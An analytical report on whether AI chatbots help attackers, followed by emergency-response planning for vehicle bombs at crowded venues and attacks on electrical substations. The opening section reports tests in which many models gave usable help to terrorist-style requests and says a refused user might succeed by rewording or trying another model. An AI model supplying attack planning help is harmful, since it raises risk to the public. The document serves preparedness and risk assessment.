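Tests of many models suggest that help is easy to find. Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog supported by the United Nations, sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses, and 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information, according to DW. ICCT describes the same result as a third of the models giving helpful answers, in which case the rest could be safe. DW's version is more specific and probably right. If so, a user refused by one model might succeed by rewording the request or trying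 almost any other model.

Very few chatbot users want to kill anyone, but if AI help made each of those few slightly more likely to carry out an attack, there could still be extra attacks nationally. This argument is sound, but we can't use it to estimate how many, because nobody knows how many would-be attackers currently stop for lack of a plan.

### The case for a small effect

Skeptics start from GAO's other finding, that the information already existed. The man who drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on January 1, 2025, killing 14 people, had also placed homemade bombs nearby, none of which detonated. According to a criminal complaint summarized by the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, the bombs were consistent with instructional videos he had downloaded from public accounts.

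The case supports the skeptics twice over. He found detailed instructions without needing a chatbot, and the instructions were not enough. All the deaths he caused came from the truck, a method that needs almost no technical planning. (A believer in large uplift could reply that a chatbot might have helped him find the fault, and nothing in the case rules that out.)

Other failures came after people had already received help from AI. In September 2026, an AI company disclosed that users in Yemen had tried to build missiles with its model and failed, according to ABC News. In Juelich's study, Islamic State West Africa Province used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen of them died in training and eight made the jump, The Decoder reported. Knowing how a stunt works doesn't mean being able to do it, and the same is presumably true of handling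 explosives.

In an essay for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, Broekaert and Clarke object that analysts have been wrong to assume that each new destructive tactic transforms terrorism or brings mass violence. They accept that new technology has often helped terrorists, as social media did with recruitment. Juelich's findings are partly consistent with their objection. Some former members told her that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, yet its use of AI "remains conventional".

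The disagreement is mainly about what stops most plots. Chatbots matter a lot if plotters mostly fail for lack of knowledge, which chatbots can supply, but less if they mostly lose their nerve, can't get materials or build something that doesn't work. For bombs, the cases tend to support the second view, since the most destructive one involved a human supplier and months of work. For shootings and stabbings, lack of knowledge or materials was never much of an obstacle, so any effect of AI would have to come through intent, where the evidence is poor.

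Planners should treat both the claim that AI changes everything and the claim that it is just a search engine as guesses until someone compares similar people with and without a chatbot.

### Faster planning and the chance of detection

Speed could matter even if AI doesn't make anyone more capable, because a plot that takes less time gives others less time to discover it. A simple calculation shows how much speed could matter, using illustrative numbers rather than police data.

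Suppose that the authorities discover plots in the planning stage at a constant weekly rate, *r*. The share still undetected after *w* weeks is then

exp(−*r* × *w*)

where exp is the exponential function. A rate of 0.10 means that the authorities find roughly one in ten of the remaining plots each week. Now let AI cut planning from eight weeks to one day, which is one-seventh of a week.

| Weekly detection rate | Undetected after eight weeks | Undetected after one day | Increase in plots that escape |
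|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 45% | 99% | 2.2 times |
| 0.02 | 85% | 99.7% | 1.17 times |

The same time saving more than doubles the number of undetected plots in one row but raises it by only a sixth in the other, because planning used to be more visible in the first case. When planners asked strangers for advice, posted on forums or visited a site repeatedly, the police had a fair chance of hearing about it, so shortening the planning by weeks lets many more plots go undetected. The police were unlikely to notice planners who read quietly at home, whether they took eight weeks or one day.

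The calculation assumes that AI changes the planning time but not the detection rate, which could in fact rise or fall. A separate GNET article warns that early research may move into conversations that are hard to observe, particularly when people use encrypted applications or run a model on their own computer, and that would lower the rate. But a commercial chatbot creates a record that its owner can examine and report to the police, which could raise it. To make up for the lost time in the table's first row, someone would have to catch about 55% of plotters during their single day of planning, compared with 15% in the second row.

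Plots can also be discovered after the planning stage. In December 2025, FBI agents arrested four people in the Mojave Desert who had allegedly gathered bomb-making materials and begun to assemble them for a test, according to the Justice Department. Faster planning would not have hidden those steps. Not every discovery depends on how long a plot lasts, either. In June 2026, a mother's tip helped expose an alleged drone plot against a UFC event at the White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mother’s tip helped unravel White House UFC drone plot*.

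These later chances reduce the number of attacks without changing the ratio. If the police stop half of all remaining plots during purchasing and building, about 22 of every 100 plots in the first row get through with slow planning and 49 with fast planning, which is still 2.2 times as many. Even if a plot escapes detection, the bomb may fail, as the ones in New Orleans did.

The factor of 2.2 also applies only to people who act as soon as they have a plan. Bartkus waited months after his AI research, and the Pirkkala attacker planned for months with access to a chatbot. The factor is therefore probably too high for attackers like them, even if planning used to be quite visible.

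### More attacks, different attacks or neither

The most defensible assumption for a local planner is that attempts will rise modestly and that some will come with less warning. Nobody has measured such a rise, but real plotters are using chatbots, the help is easy to get, and it would be surprising if it never turned an idle idea into an attempt. Even if attempts doubled nationally, the chance of one in any given county would still be small, so the increase alone would rarely justify a large purchase.

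There is less reason to expect different kinds of attacks. The people in these cases used vehicles, guns, knives and homemade explosives, all of which responders faced before chatbots existed. GAO's four plans also involved familiar weapons, though the drone was a partial exception.

This assessment would change if someone with no training, partner or earlier practice used a chatbot to build a large device that worked. The Las Vegas explosion is not such a case, because Livelsberger was a trained soldier and the blast did little damage. The Palm Springs bombing comes closer, but it involved a supplier and months of experiments. If such a case occurs, planners should raise their estimate of how many people can carry out a serious bombing, not only of how many will try.

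## Preparing for a vehicle bomb at a crowded place

If AI makes attempts somewhat more common but doesn't much change the weapons, departments can prepare for a vehicle bomb by studying how responders handled earlier attacks. Three American attacks are relevant, although none exactly matches GAO's scenario of a vehicle bomb beside a crowd. At the Boston Marathon in 2013, two brothers set off bombs hidden in backpacks. In Nashville in 2020, a man blew up a recreational vehicle early on Christmas morning, after broadcasting a warning from it. In New Orleans in January 2025, a man killed people on Bourbon Street with a pickup truck, but his bombs failed to explode.

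The fullest account of any of these attacks is the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *After Action Report for the Response to the 2013 Boston Marathon Bombings* (2014). The sources on New Orleans are *New Orleans EMS Response to the 2025 New Years Day Terror Attack* (2026), a set of slides by Marino, who directed the city's emergency medical service, and the *2025 Mass Casualty Incident After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2025) from GOHSEP, the state's emergency management office. They give different numbers of injured. The sources on Nashville also differ. CHDS's *2020 Nashville Bombing* lists three injured, while ASIS International's *Panel Finds Police Could Have Done More to Prevent Nashville Bombing* (2021) lists eight.

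| | Boston | Nashville | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of attack | 2:49 p.m. | About 6:30 a.m. | 3:17 a.m. |
| Deaths, excluding attackers | 3 | 0 | 14 |
| Injured | 264 | 3 or 8 | 49 or 57 |
| Patients taken by ambulance | 118 | Not known | 29 |
| Time to move patients | 48 minutes for the last critical patient | Not known | 95 minutes for all 29 |

Chiefs like to cite Boston because every patient who reached a hospital after the marathon bombing survived. But the city had a staffed medical tent and 16 ambulances near the finish line, and private companies committed 73 more after a single radio call. New Orleans, which was busy on the night it was attacked, normally has at least 21 ambulances on duty for the whole city. An ordinary county with a conference at its biggest hotel would have fewer ambulances than either city.

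### Before the event

Boston and the seven other communities on the marathon route start planning together each January and finish with a tabletop exercise, but in 2013 each agency still had its own plan. Separate plans are quicker to write and easier for each agency's staff to use, but contradictions and gaps can go unnoticed. For example, several of Boston's plans listed places to shelter runners, but none explained how the runners would get there. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts recommended a single plan for all agencies. A chief with no time to develop one could at least compare the police, fire and venue plans to see whether two of them use the same parking lot for different purposes.

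Venue staff need a part in the planning because they control the doors and loudspeakers. *Bomb Threat Guidance* (2024), from the Secure Community Network, a security organization for Jewish communities, advises sites to name their decision makers, choose places to shelter and mark several evacuation routes before any threat arrives. Naming a deputy for each decision maker also helps, since the manager may be at home on a Saturday night.

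Vehicle barriers are the main way to keep a bomb at a distance. *Protective Measures*, from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommends making that distance as large as possible and adding temporary outer and inner perimeters at sites with elevated risk. But a barrier strong enough to stop a truck will also stop an ambulance. At the marathon, responders had to climb over interlocking metal racks or walk to the end of the block to start taking them apart. CISA's *Vehicle Incident Prevention and Mitigation Security Guide* (2024) says that no one arrangement suits every site, so planners have to decide how to balance protection against emergency access at their own site, preferably after timing a crew as it opens the barrier.

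Barriers also fail when they are poorly maintained or left open. The president of a security firm told Good Morning America (2025) that the firm's assessment of the French Quarter, years before the attack, found some bollards broken and others left down for convenience. A protection plan fails if staff routinely prop a barrier open for deliveries. Scheduling deliveries for hours when the crowd is absent gives them much less reason to do so.

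A single staging area for ambulances and fire engines is easier to run, but having several makes it less likely that one threat or traffic jam will hold up every vehicle. The Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team's *Vehicle Borne Improvised Explosive Device (VBIED)* (2018), a set of checklists by federal agencies including the FBI, suggests several staging areas for larger events, with separate entrances for responders. Boston had to move its second staging area several times because officials thought the locations were at risk.

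Staging farther away adds little travel time. At 20 miles per hour, an ambulance covers 2,400 feet, the official preferred distance for a van bomb, in about 82 seconds. That assumes an open road, so the police need to protect a lane in each direction. In Boston, police dispatchers repeatedly reminded officers by radio not to block the streets with their cars.

Hospitals should know about the event too. On the day of the 2013 Boston Marathon, Massachusetts counted available beds at Boston hospitals at 8:10 a.m. and again at 1 p.m., and many hospitals had opened their emergency operations centers before the bombs went off. The city had not opened its own center, and took about half an hour to open it after the bombing. Few counties could afford to staff such a center for every concert. At a minimum, they could call each hospital on the morning of the event to confirm the bed count and a phone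 number that someone will answer.

### A suspicious vehicle

Most badly parked vans are harmless. Clearing a full convention center for each one would be expensive and would teach people to ignore the next warning, but waiting for certainty might use up the only minutes available. Someone therefore needs the authority to act on incomplete information.

*What to Do Bomb Threat*, an archived CISA page, makes the facility's supervisors, the police or both responsible for assessing the threat and advising people whether to leave or shelter. Sharing that responsibility can cause problems. A manager who hears of a suspicious van may pull the fire alarm, which sends people out through the nearest doors, including those facing the van, and on to the usual assembly point in the parking lot. The police and the venue should agree in advance that the manager can start an evacuation alone if the danger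 seems immediate, but that whoever starts it announces over the loudspeakers which way to go.

The official distances are in CISA's *Bomb Threat Stand-Off Card* (2025), which the agency produced with the FBI.

| Vehicle | Mandatory evacuation distance | Preferred evacuation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 320 feet | 1,900 feet |
| SUV or van | 400 feet | 2,400 feet |
| Small delivery truck | 640 feet | 3,800 feet |
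| Container or water truck | 860 feet | 5,100 feet |
| Semi-trailer | 1,570 feet | 9,300 feet |

Everyone inside the mandatory distance has to leave, whether they are indoors or outdoors. The area between the mandatory and preferred distances is called the shelter-in-place zone. People there should move out to the preferred distance if they can, and otherwise go inside a building, away from windows and outer walls.

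That is a change from older advice. The New Mexico General Services Department's *Bomb Threat Stand-Off Chart* (2021) told people in the middle zone to take shelter at once and warned against anyone being outdoors there, even to evacuate. A commander using an old card would therefore give roughly the opposite order from one using a new card. The distances have changed too. The outer distance for a car is 1,500 feet on the New Mexico chart, compared with 1,900 now. Fire Engineering's *Vehicle-Borne Improvised Explosive Devices* recommends staging at least 1,500 to 1,750 feet away, which is also less than the current preferred distance for every vehicle in the table. Replacing the old cards is probably the cheapest improvement a department can make.

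Both versions of the advice for the middle zone, leaving and sheltering, have merit. Walking away increases the distance, and blast pressure falls quickly with distance. But people on the street have no protection from flying fragments, which travel farther than the dangerous part of the blast. Sheltering looks better when time is short and the far side of a building is close, while leaving looks better when the route is clear and the crowd is calm. A crowd that has stopped on the sidewalk or gathered in a glass lobby to watch has neither distance nor cover, so someone needs to move it away or into shelter. *Bomb Threat Stand-Off Distances*, a 2006 chart, notes that a small explosion may come before a larger one, which is a reason to keep people away from windows even after a bang.

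According to the New Mexico chart's notes, the distances are based on the largest amount of explosive that could reasonably fit in each vehicle, so they are cautious for a partly filled one. The mandatory distance rises with roughly the cube root of the weight, so if the load were twice as heavy as assumed, the distance should be only about 26% longer.

Classifying the vehicle may be harder. CISA's current card groups vans with SUVs, at 400 feet, but the Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team grouped them with what the card calls small delivery trucks, at 640 feet. Both could be right, because "van" covers everything from a family minivan to a high-roofed cargo vehicle. For a large cargo van, the longer distance would be sensible if there are enough officers to enforce it. Officers should also stop using radios and phones, including phone cameras, close to the vehicle, because the team warns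 that transmissions might affect an explosive device.

Nashville is the best American example of an evacuation before a vehicle bomb exploded. HSToday, a homeland security news site, credits the police who cleared nearby buildings with preventing deaths, which seems right because the blast damaged more than 40 buildings. Planners should be careful about expecting the same result elsewhere. The bomber gave a warning, few people were about at 6:30 on Christmas morning, and the director of the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation thought the aim was more destruction than death. An attacker who wanted to kill a crowd would be unlikely to give a warning.

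### The first report and the command post

After an explosion, 911 centers receive more calls than they can answer, and the calls contradict one another. Seven minutes after the Boston bombs, the fire department received a report of an explosion and fire at the John F. Kennedy Library, about five miles away. It was an accidental electrical fire, but officials treated it as a possible third attack for some hours. Dispatchers had to send crews to it, which is a good reason not to commit every unit to the first address.

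A report from the first responder on the scene is worth more than dozens of calls, if it comes before that person starts treating patients. A useful first report gives the exact location, a rough number of patients, visible dangers, a safe way in and a place for others to wait. Thirty seconds on the radio may bring twenty ambulances to the right side of the street, though the delay feels wrong to a paramedic with a bleeding patient in front of them. In New Orleans, ambulance crews saw the attack happen and one of their members took command. Marino recommends training staff of every rank to take command until someone relieves them.

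Ambulances already on their way can drive straight in or wait for directions. In Boston, a captain ordered them to hold their positions until commanders knew where the bombs had gone off, while police, medical volunteers and bystanders already there treated the injured. The first ambulance with a patient left nine minutes after the explosion, so the pause was short. But severe bleeding can kill in a few minutes, so an order to wait should not be open-ended. If nobody can say what the crews are waiting for, the commander should send some of them in.

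Senior officers in Boston found one another on the street almost immediately and began to act as a unified command. By 3:28 p.m., 39 minutes after the first bomb, they were working from a hotel one block away. Commanders who stay close to the scene can see what is happening, but they share its dangers and tend to get drawn into small problems. They can think and talk if they move back, provided that the new location is equipped as an office. The Boston hotel didn't have enough phones, outlets or computers because nobody had picked it beforehand.

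Responders also had trouble communicating with people away from the scene. Calls overloaded the mobile network, though text messages got through. The radio channel set aside for unified command went largely unused because some agencies didn't know how to reach it. In New Orleans, several people reported different things from the same scene, according to GOHSEP, which has since introduced a standard short report. Marino complains that requests for help came from multiple points. This can bring a commander three times as many ambulances as needed, or none if each agency believes another has called.

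### Secondary devices and zones

A secondary device is an additional bomb meant to harm responders or people fleeing the first. The second Boston bomb exploded 13 seconds after the first and 180 yards away, before anyone could respond, so responders had good reason to expect a third. Over the next five hours, officials issued 61 alerts about suspicious packages. Bomb technicians checked every package, along with the many bags spectators had dropped as they ran, and found no more bombs. They needed 12 hours to clear the scene.

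If each of the 61 alerts had stopped medical work for ten minutes, the stoppages would have totaled more than ten hours in a five-hour period. Crews therefore can't withdraw for every report, but ignoring them all would be reckless. The practical course is to search first the places where crews will treat patients, park and command, and the routes between them. Meanwhile, crews can carry the badly injured away from the blast site instead of treating them at length beside abandoned bags. At 3:20 p.m. commanders moved ambulances away from part of Boylston Street because of a "confirmed" device that turned out not to exist. The order was reasonable, but critical patients were still waiting, and it would have been worth asking who had confirmed the device.

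Police and fire services divide such a scene into three zones, terms also used in NFPA 3000, the National Fire Protection Association's standard for active shooters and other hostile events. The hot zone has a direct and immediate threat, such as a gunman or a suspected device, and only armed police or bomb technicians should enter it. In the warm zone, a threat is possible but nobody has found one. In the cold zone, crews can reasonably expect to be safe, so they use it for staging and longer treatment. The boundaries move, so a treatment area becomes part of the hot zone if someone finds a suspicious bag beside it.

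Most of the injured will be in the warm zone, and medics can reach them in three ways. They can wait for police to declare the whole scene safe, which would have taken 12 hours in Boston. They can go in alone. Or they can enter as a rescue task force, a small team of medics with a police escort that controls bleeding and carries people out. The third is the usual recommendation, and Boston-area agencies had practiced giving medical care under police protection before the marathon. It requires officers whom the police also need for the perimeter and the search for suspects. An escort also protects medics less from bombs than from guns, because officers can shoot back at an attacker but cannot see inside a bag. A bomb technician or a dog team should check the route as soon as one is free.

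In New Orleans, responders had not agreed on zones, so ambulance crews who saw police around them assumed the scene was safe. They did not know about the shootout or the possible explosives in the truck, and Marino writes that they "were in fact in danger the entire time". The devices did not explode, so the mistake hurt no one. A supervisor can check for the same problem at any incident by asking a medic which zone they are in.

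Hospitals also need to be told when tests find no contamination. Within about five minutes of the Boston explosions, firefighters and National Guard specialists had checked the air for chemical and radiological contamination and found none. Commanders knew by 3 p.m., but nobody told the hospitals, several of which seriously considered decontaminating patients before treating them. They decided against it, partly because they made the dangerous assumption that hearing nothing meant the tests were clear.

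### Triage and bleeding control

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Crews usually mark those who need treatment immediately as red, those who can wait as yellow and those with minor injuries as green. Boston's ambulance service uses a method called SALT, for sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, and treatment or transport. A medic first sorts the crowd quickly by who can walk, who can respond and who is lying still. The medic then assesses each person, starting with those lying still, and gives only treatment that takes seconds and may save a life, such as tightening a tourniquet around a bleeding limb.

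The hardest part is withholding care that patients would get on a normal day. New Orleans crews usually try to resuscitate a person whose heart has stopped from an injury, but Marino explains that in a mass-casualty incident they have to give priority to people with a better chance of survival. They found 12 people dead and marked 12 patients red. If crews had spent twenty minutes on each of the dead, they would have spent a combined four hours on people who were very unlikely to live. The public and many police officers don't know that crews work this way, so joint training should cover it.

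Skipping triage labels saves time at the scene. In Boston the first medics arrived on foot or by golf cart without triage tags, and commanders then dropped formal triage because the scene was still unsafe. Crews loaded the most badly injured patients and left, which one paramedic called "scoop and go". No patient was medically harmed as a result, but several hospitals had trouble sorting and tracking the people who arrived. When nobody keeps a list of patients, families asking for a missing relative are often the first to find out. As a compromise, Massachusetts suggests using a colored ribbon at the scene, which takes a moment, and adding a written tag later, for instance in the ambulance.

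Crews bring patients to a casualty collection point, where a few medics can watch many people and ambulances can load. Its position is a compromise between a short carry and a safe distance. Boston's was the medical tent, which received 97 of the injured, according to a presentation published by the Rhode Island Emergency Management Agency (RIEMA). The tent stood 75 yards (225 feet) from the first bomb. That worked well with small bombs that had already exploded, but it is inside the mandatory distance even for a car bomb. If a second suspicious vehicle were nearby, crews would have to use a point farther away and accept the longer carry.

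New Orleans opened two casualty collection points, one two blocks down Bourbon Street and another for stable patients at the corner of Canal Street. A second point shortens the carry at a long scene and keeps the walking injured from crowding the worst cases. It also needs its own medics, and one officer has to send ambulances to both points. If ambulances sit empty at one point while red-tagged patients wait at the other, that officer has lost track of where they are needed.

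Patients triaged as green need to be reassessed, because a blast can damage the lungs and abdomen of someone who seems fine at first. The Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team lists both among the injuries that may show up late. A person who walked away from the explosion but is short of breath half an hour later needs a higher triage priority.

### Spreading patients among hospitals

A crew with a dying patient wants to go to the nearest hospital, which is usually the right choice for one patient, but sending sixty patients there would overwhelm it. Boston spread its ambulance patients across nine hospitals, none of which received more than 23, about a fifth of the total. A central dispatch office assigned each ambulance a destination at first, and then loading officers at the scene took over.

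GOHSEP reports that University Medical Center took most of the casualties in New Orleans. It is the city's main trauma center, so it was the right place for many of them. Concentrating patients at one hospital would have been more worrying if there had been as many casualties as in Boston.

Ambulances carry only some of the victims to hospital. Marino counted 71 victims in the New Orleans attack, of whom 12 died at the scene and 29 left by ambulance. The other 30, about half of the survivors, reached care another way or did not need it immediately. In Boston, too, ambulances carried fewer than half of the 264 injured, though some of the rest sought help only days later. People who come by car or on foot mostly choose the nearest hospital, and some are badly hurt. A loading officer who counts only ambulances will think that hospital has room when its hallways are already full. Someone at each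 hospital should report the number of arrivals every ten minutes or so, including people who came on their own.

Beds are also not the only limit. So many Boston patients needed amputations that hospitals had to borrow surgical kits from one another.

### Preserving evidence

Every vehicle bombing is a crime scene, but saving lives comes first. Crews can move any living patient at once and still protect evidence by leaving the dead where they are, keeping engines off the debris where there is another way in, and avoiding washing down the street. Fragments may land far away, so the Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team suggests reusing the preferred evacuation distance as the boundary for collecting evidence once the rescue is over.

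After a bombing, much of the evidence goes to hospitals with the patients. In Boston, detectives went to hospitals to collect clothing, phones and shrapnel that surgeons had removed. The detectives did not hinder treatment, but nobody had explained to staff or families why they were taking these things, and some were frightened. A sheet of instructions and a supply of labeled bags in each emergency department would have prevented most of the confusion and fear.

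Protecting the scene can go too far. Police kept out the city's building inspectors, who wanted to check that damaged structures were safe for the investigators working beneath them. An escorted inspection would have disturbed very little.

### A worked example

Consider an invented convention center, Millbrook Hall, with 3,000 people inside and city blocks 400 feet long. A guard reports a suspicious van on the street outside, and the police commander decides to treat it as a possible bomb. CISA's card gives 400 feet as the mandatory distance and 2,400 as the preferred one. The area within a distance *r* is

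π × *r*²

and with blocks of length *b*, the number of places where a street crosses the edge of that circle is about 8 × *r* / *b*.

| Distance | Area to clear | Street crossings to close |
|---|---|---|
| 400 feet | 11.5 acres | 8 |
| 2,400 feet | 415 acres | 48 |

The outer circle is six times as wide as the inner one, so it has 36 times the area. Few police departments can find 48 officers within minutes, so the commander clears the inner circle first and closes only the main roads into the outer one, adding barriers or parked city trucks as they become available. If the van were large enough to count as a small delivery truck, the outer area would grow to 1,041 acres, with 76 crossings.

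Getting people out also takes time. If the doors on the far side of the hall let out 200 people a minute, the last person leaves the building after 15 minutes. At a walking speed of 3 feet per second, that person needs another 13 minutes to walk 2,400 feet, which brings the total to 28 minutes.

Now suppose the van explodes after ten minutes. A thousand people are still inside, and roughly 440 have come out so recently that they are on the street within 400 feet of the van. (For simplicity, this assumes they start walking from the van.) Nobody from the hall has reached the preferred distance. The evacuation was still the right decision, because it got about 1,560 people beyond the mandatory distance, but the example shows why the commander should not wait for a bomb technician's opinion before starting one.

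Responders find 120 living patients: 30 red, 40 yellow and 50 green. The county and its neighbors gather 20 ambulances. Each carries one red patient or two yellow ones, and a round trip takes 40 minutes. The first group of ambulances leaves ten minutes after the explosion.

| Minutes after the explosion | Red patients leaving | Yellow patients leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 20 |
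| 90 | 0 | 20 |

The last red patient leaves after 50 minutes, about the same as in Boston. With 12 ambulances instead of 20, the last would leave after 90 minutes. At least 15 ambulances are needed to meet the 50-minute mark, because they can take the red patients in two groups of 15. The green patients can travel by bus with a medic, preferably to hospitals that are not receiving red patients.

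This uses every ambulance for 90 minutes, while other emergencies, such as heart attacks, continue. New Orleans handles about 70,000 calls a year, or eight an hour, so a city of its size would expect around 12 other calls in that time. The county therefore needs either more ambulances than the table implies or a list, written in advance, of the calls that can wait.

Four hospitals within reach say they can take a total of 32 red (critically injured) patients: 12 at the nearest trauma center, 10 at another, and 6 and 4 at two smaller hospitals. There are now 35 such patients, three more than the hospitals said they could take, because five have reached the nearest trauma center by car in addition to the original 30.

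| Hospital | Places for red patients | Arrived by car | Sent by ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest trauma center | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Second trauma center | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| First smaller hospital | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Second smaller hospital | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Hospital in the next county | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The loading officer has to send three patients farther away, choosing those most likely to survive the drive. The longer trips will delay some of the patients tagged yellow. If nobody had called the next county's hospital before the event, the officer would have to call it now, over a crowded phone network.

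### What a plan made with a chatbot would change

The clearest change is in timing. Both of the bomb plans that GAO obtained were timed to public events, and one included a timeline of the attack, which the report re-creates with redactions. Attackers could always look up an event calendar, so AI only makes this more convenient, but it does make a badly timed attack less likely. Marino counts the 3 a.m. timing of the New Orleans attack among the city's strokes of luck, because Bourbon Street was much fuller at midnight. Emergency planners should assume that an attack will come when the crowd is largest.

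An emergency manager could use the same published calendars to find the hours when the county's larger venues are most crowded, then check how many ambulances are on duty at those times. Hiding the calendars would be impractical because the public needs them to attend events.

Hotels and convention centers, the targets in those plans, hold events every week and rarely have ambulances standing by. Boston's response to the marathon bombing, by contrast, grew out of months of preparation for a single day. Departments that plan in detail only for their largest events would benefit from a shorter plan, with a staging area, a command post and a hospital list, for any venue that regularly holds a few thousand people.

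First responders may also get less warning. The Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team listed ten vehicle-bomb incidents in the United States since 2009. Eight involved undercover investigations, and in several of those the authorities supplied the would-be bomber with a harmless device. People who ask a chatbot for help instead of a stranger are less likely to meet an undercover agent. If many plotters do this, a larger share of the suspicious vehicles that crews encounter will hold real bombs, although the great majority will still hold none.

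An attacker following a chatbot plan that contains mistakes, such as the nonexistent roads in GAO's tests, might abandon the vehicle some blocks from the intended target. Crews should therefore measure every distance from the vehicle, not from the venue they assume was the target.

The work after an explosion stays the same, and so do the evacuation distances, which depend on the size of the vehicle.

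## Preparing for an attack on electrical substations

Departments need one plan for the crew sent to a substation under attack and another for the days-long outage that may follow. GAO's two grid tests, one involving a drone and the other firearms, covered only the attack itself, but earlier attacks provide evidence for both plans.

When a substation fails, the utility's control room tries to reroute power to the affected customers. They stay without power if there is no other route or the remaining lines cannot carry the extra load. Large transformers are the hardest equipment to replace. They can weigh over 200 tons, are built to order and take more than two years to deliver, according to the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point. HSToday's *Interdependency* puts the wait at up to five years, and notes that storms mostly bring down lines and the small transformers on poles.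 A utility's good record after hurricanes is therefore weak evidence of how quickly it would recover from an attack. But customers rarely have to wait for a new transformer, because the utility may be able to repair the old one, install a spare or reroute the power.

### Attacks and plots since 2013

On April 16, 2013, gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, an attack described in Power Magazine's *Grid Security Gets Physical* (2014). The damage cost about $15 million and took 27 days to repair, but no customers lost power because the utility rerouted it. The authorities have never announced an arrest.

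Gunfire disabled two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, on Saturday, December 3, 2022, and more than 45,000 customers lost power shortly after 7 p.m. About 35,000 were still without it on Tuesday (WYSU, 2022). A customer is an account, usually a household, so many more people lost power. WYSU's *Duke Energy says it has completed repairs on N.C. power equipment* (2022) gives midnight on Wednesday as the expected time of full restoration, about 101 hours after the outage began. The sheriff put the damage at "millions of dollars", according to OPB's *What we know about the attack on two North Carolina power substations* (2022).

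One resident, Karin Zoanelli, died after the outage stopped her oxygen concentrator, and the medical examiner ruled her death a homicide. Investigators have still made no arrests, according to WSOC-TV's *Moore County family seeks justice four years after fatal substation attack* (2026), despite a reward of up to $100,000 (Transformers Magazine, *Mystery lingers after Moore County substation attack*). North Carolina increased its penalties for such attacks in December 2023 (ABC11, *Targeted attack on Duke Energy power grids in Moore County remains unsolved*). Longer sentences probably deter few attackers who don't expect to be caught.

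On December 3, 2026, Zachary Rosenthal pleaded guilty over seven attacks in Oregon and Washington between August and December 2022. The attacks caused about $911,000 in damage and cut power to about 8,592 people, according to OPB's *Washington man pleads guilty to string of power station attacks* (2026). Rosenthal wanted to steal during the blackouts, according to his plea agreement, although federal officials had warned at the time of a possible link to neo-Nazi groups. Police commanders should therefore treat a deliberate outage as possible cover for burglary and send some patrols to shops without power.

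Other attackers have received long sentences. A California engineer got 10 years for two bombings, according to the Justice Department's *Engineer Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Bombings of PG&E Transformers*. A Canadian man got 25 years for attacks in North and South Dakota and was ordered to pay $2.1 million in restitution, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Canadian Man Sentenced to 25 Years for Destruction of Energy Facilities*.

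The Nashville plot of 2024 is the closest American case to GAO's drone test. Skyler Philippi drove to a site near a substation with undercover agents he believed were accomplices. According to the Justice Department, the drone was switched on and an armed explosive device lay beside it when officers arrested him. He pleaded guilty, faced up to life in prison, and was due for sentencing on January 8, 2026.

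Two substation cases became public in 2026. On February 19, a man from Albany, New York, drove through the gate of a Nevada substation, hit equipment and shot himself. Police called it a "terrorism-related event" (Newsday, 2026). WaterISAC, a security network for water utilities, reported that the crash caused no significant damage and no outage (*Incident Report*, 2026). In November, an Arizona grand jury indicted a man who prosecutors say planted a homemade bomb at a substation and injured himself (Focal News, *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage*, 2026).

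| Attack or plot | Cut off | Length of outage | Damage | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, 2013 | Nobody | None | About $15 million | No arrest announced |
| Moore County, 2022 | More than 45,000 customers | About 101 hours | "Millions of dollars" | No arrests |
| Oregon and Washington, 2022 | About 8,592 people | Not known | About $911,000 | Guilty plea |
| Nashville plot, 2024 | Nobody | None | None | Guilty plea |
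| Nevada, 2026 | Nobody | None | Not significant | Attacker died |
| Arizona case, 2026 | Not known | Not known | Nearly $148,000 | Indictment |

Repair costs are a poor measure of how much an attack affects a county. The Metcalf attack cost about 16 times as much to repair as the attacks in Oregon and Washington, but customers kept their power. Long outages also happen in cities. Arson in Berlin on January 3, 2026, left 45,000 households without power for five days, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Rising Attacks on Power Grids Push Utilities to Prepare*.

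Incident counts are harder to use than individual cases. *State of the Interconnection 2025* (2025), from WECC, which oversees reliability in the western grid, lists 220 physical security incidents in 2024, up from 107 in 2023. But it attributes the increase largely to one organization that reported many more minor incidents, and the total includes theft, vandalism and suspicious activity. The electricity industry's information center, the E-ISAC, grades incidents from 0 to 3, and put far fewer than 1% of those in 2024 at the top level. A more worrying increase came in 2022, when deliberate physical damage to major grid facilities rose by 77%, according to RTO Insider's *DOE* (2023).

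Michael Ball, the head of the E-ISAC, told Congress that the center knew of no specific, credible and imminent threat to the grid, and that the effects of physical attacks had so far been local (*Testimony of Michael Ball*, 2025). A fire department is therefore much more likely to respond to a metal theft at a substation than to a terrorist attack. Firefighters can be electrocuted in either case, so training for the site will be useful even if no attack happens.

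### At the substation fence

The first call may not mention an attack. *FBI and Police Investigate Attempted Attack on Power Substation Near Boulder City* (HSToday, 2026) says that police in Nevada received a report of a vehicle accident and possible shots. *Suspect electrocuted while tampering with Mesa utility substation, police say* (Weiss, 2026) describes officers on a welfare check who found a person electrocuted inside a substation. A dispatch center can prepare by flagging every substation in its mapping system. If a crash, fire or welfare check were reported at a flagged address, the dispatcher would then call the utility's control room and warn the responding crew before it arrives.

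If there is any sign of shooting, fire and medical crews should stop out of view of the substation and wait for the police. A gunman may be outside the fence, so the police also have to search the surrounding ground. The agencies can use the same zones and unified command as at a bombing, but a utility representative should be at the command post from the start. The representative should know the site and be able to speak directly to the control room, because a message sent through a customer-service line could arrive too late to help with the fire.

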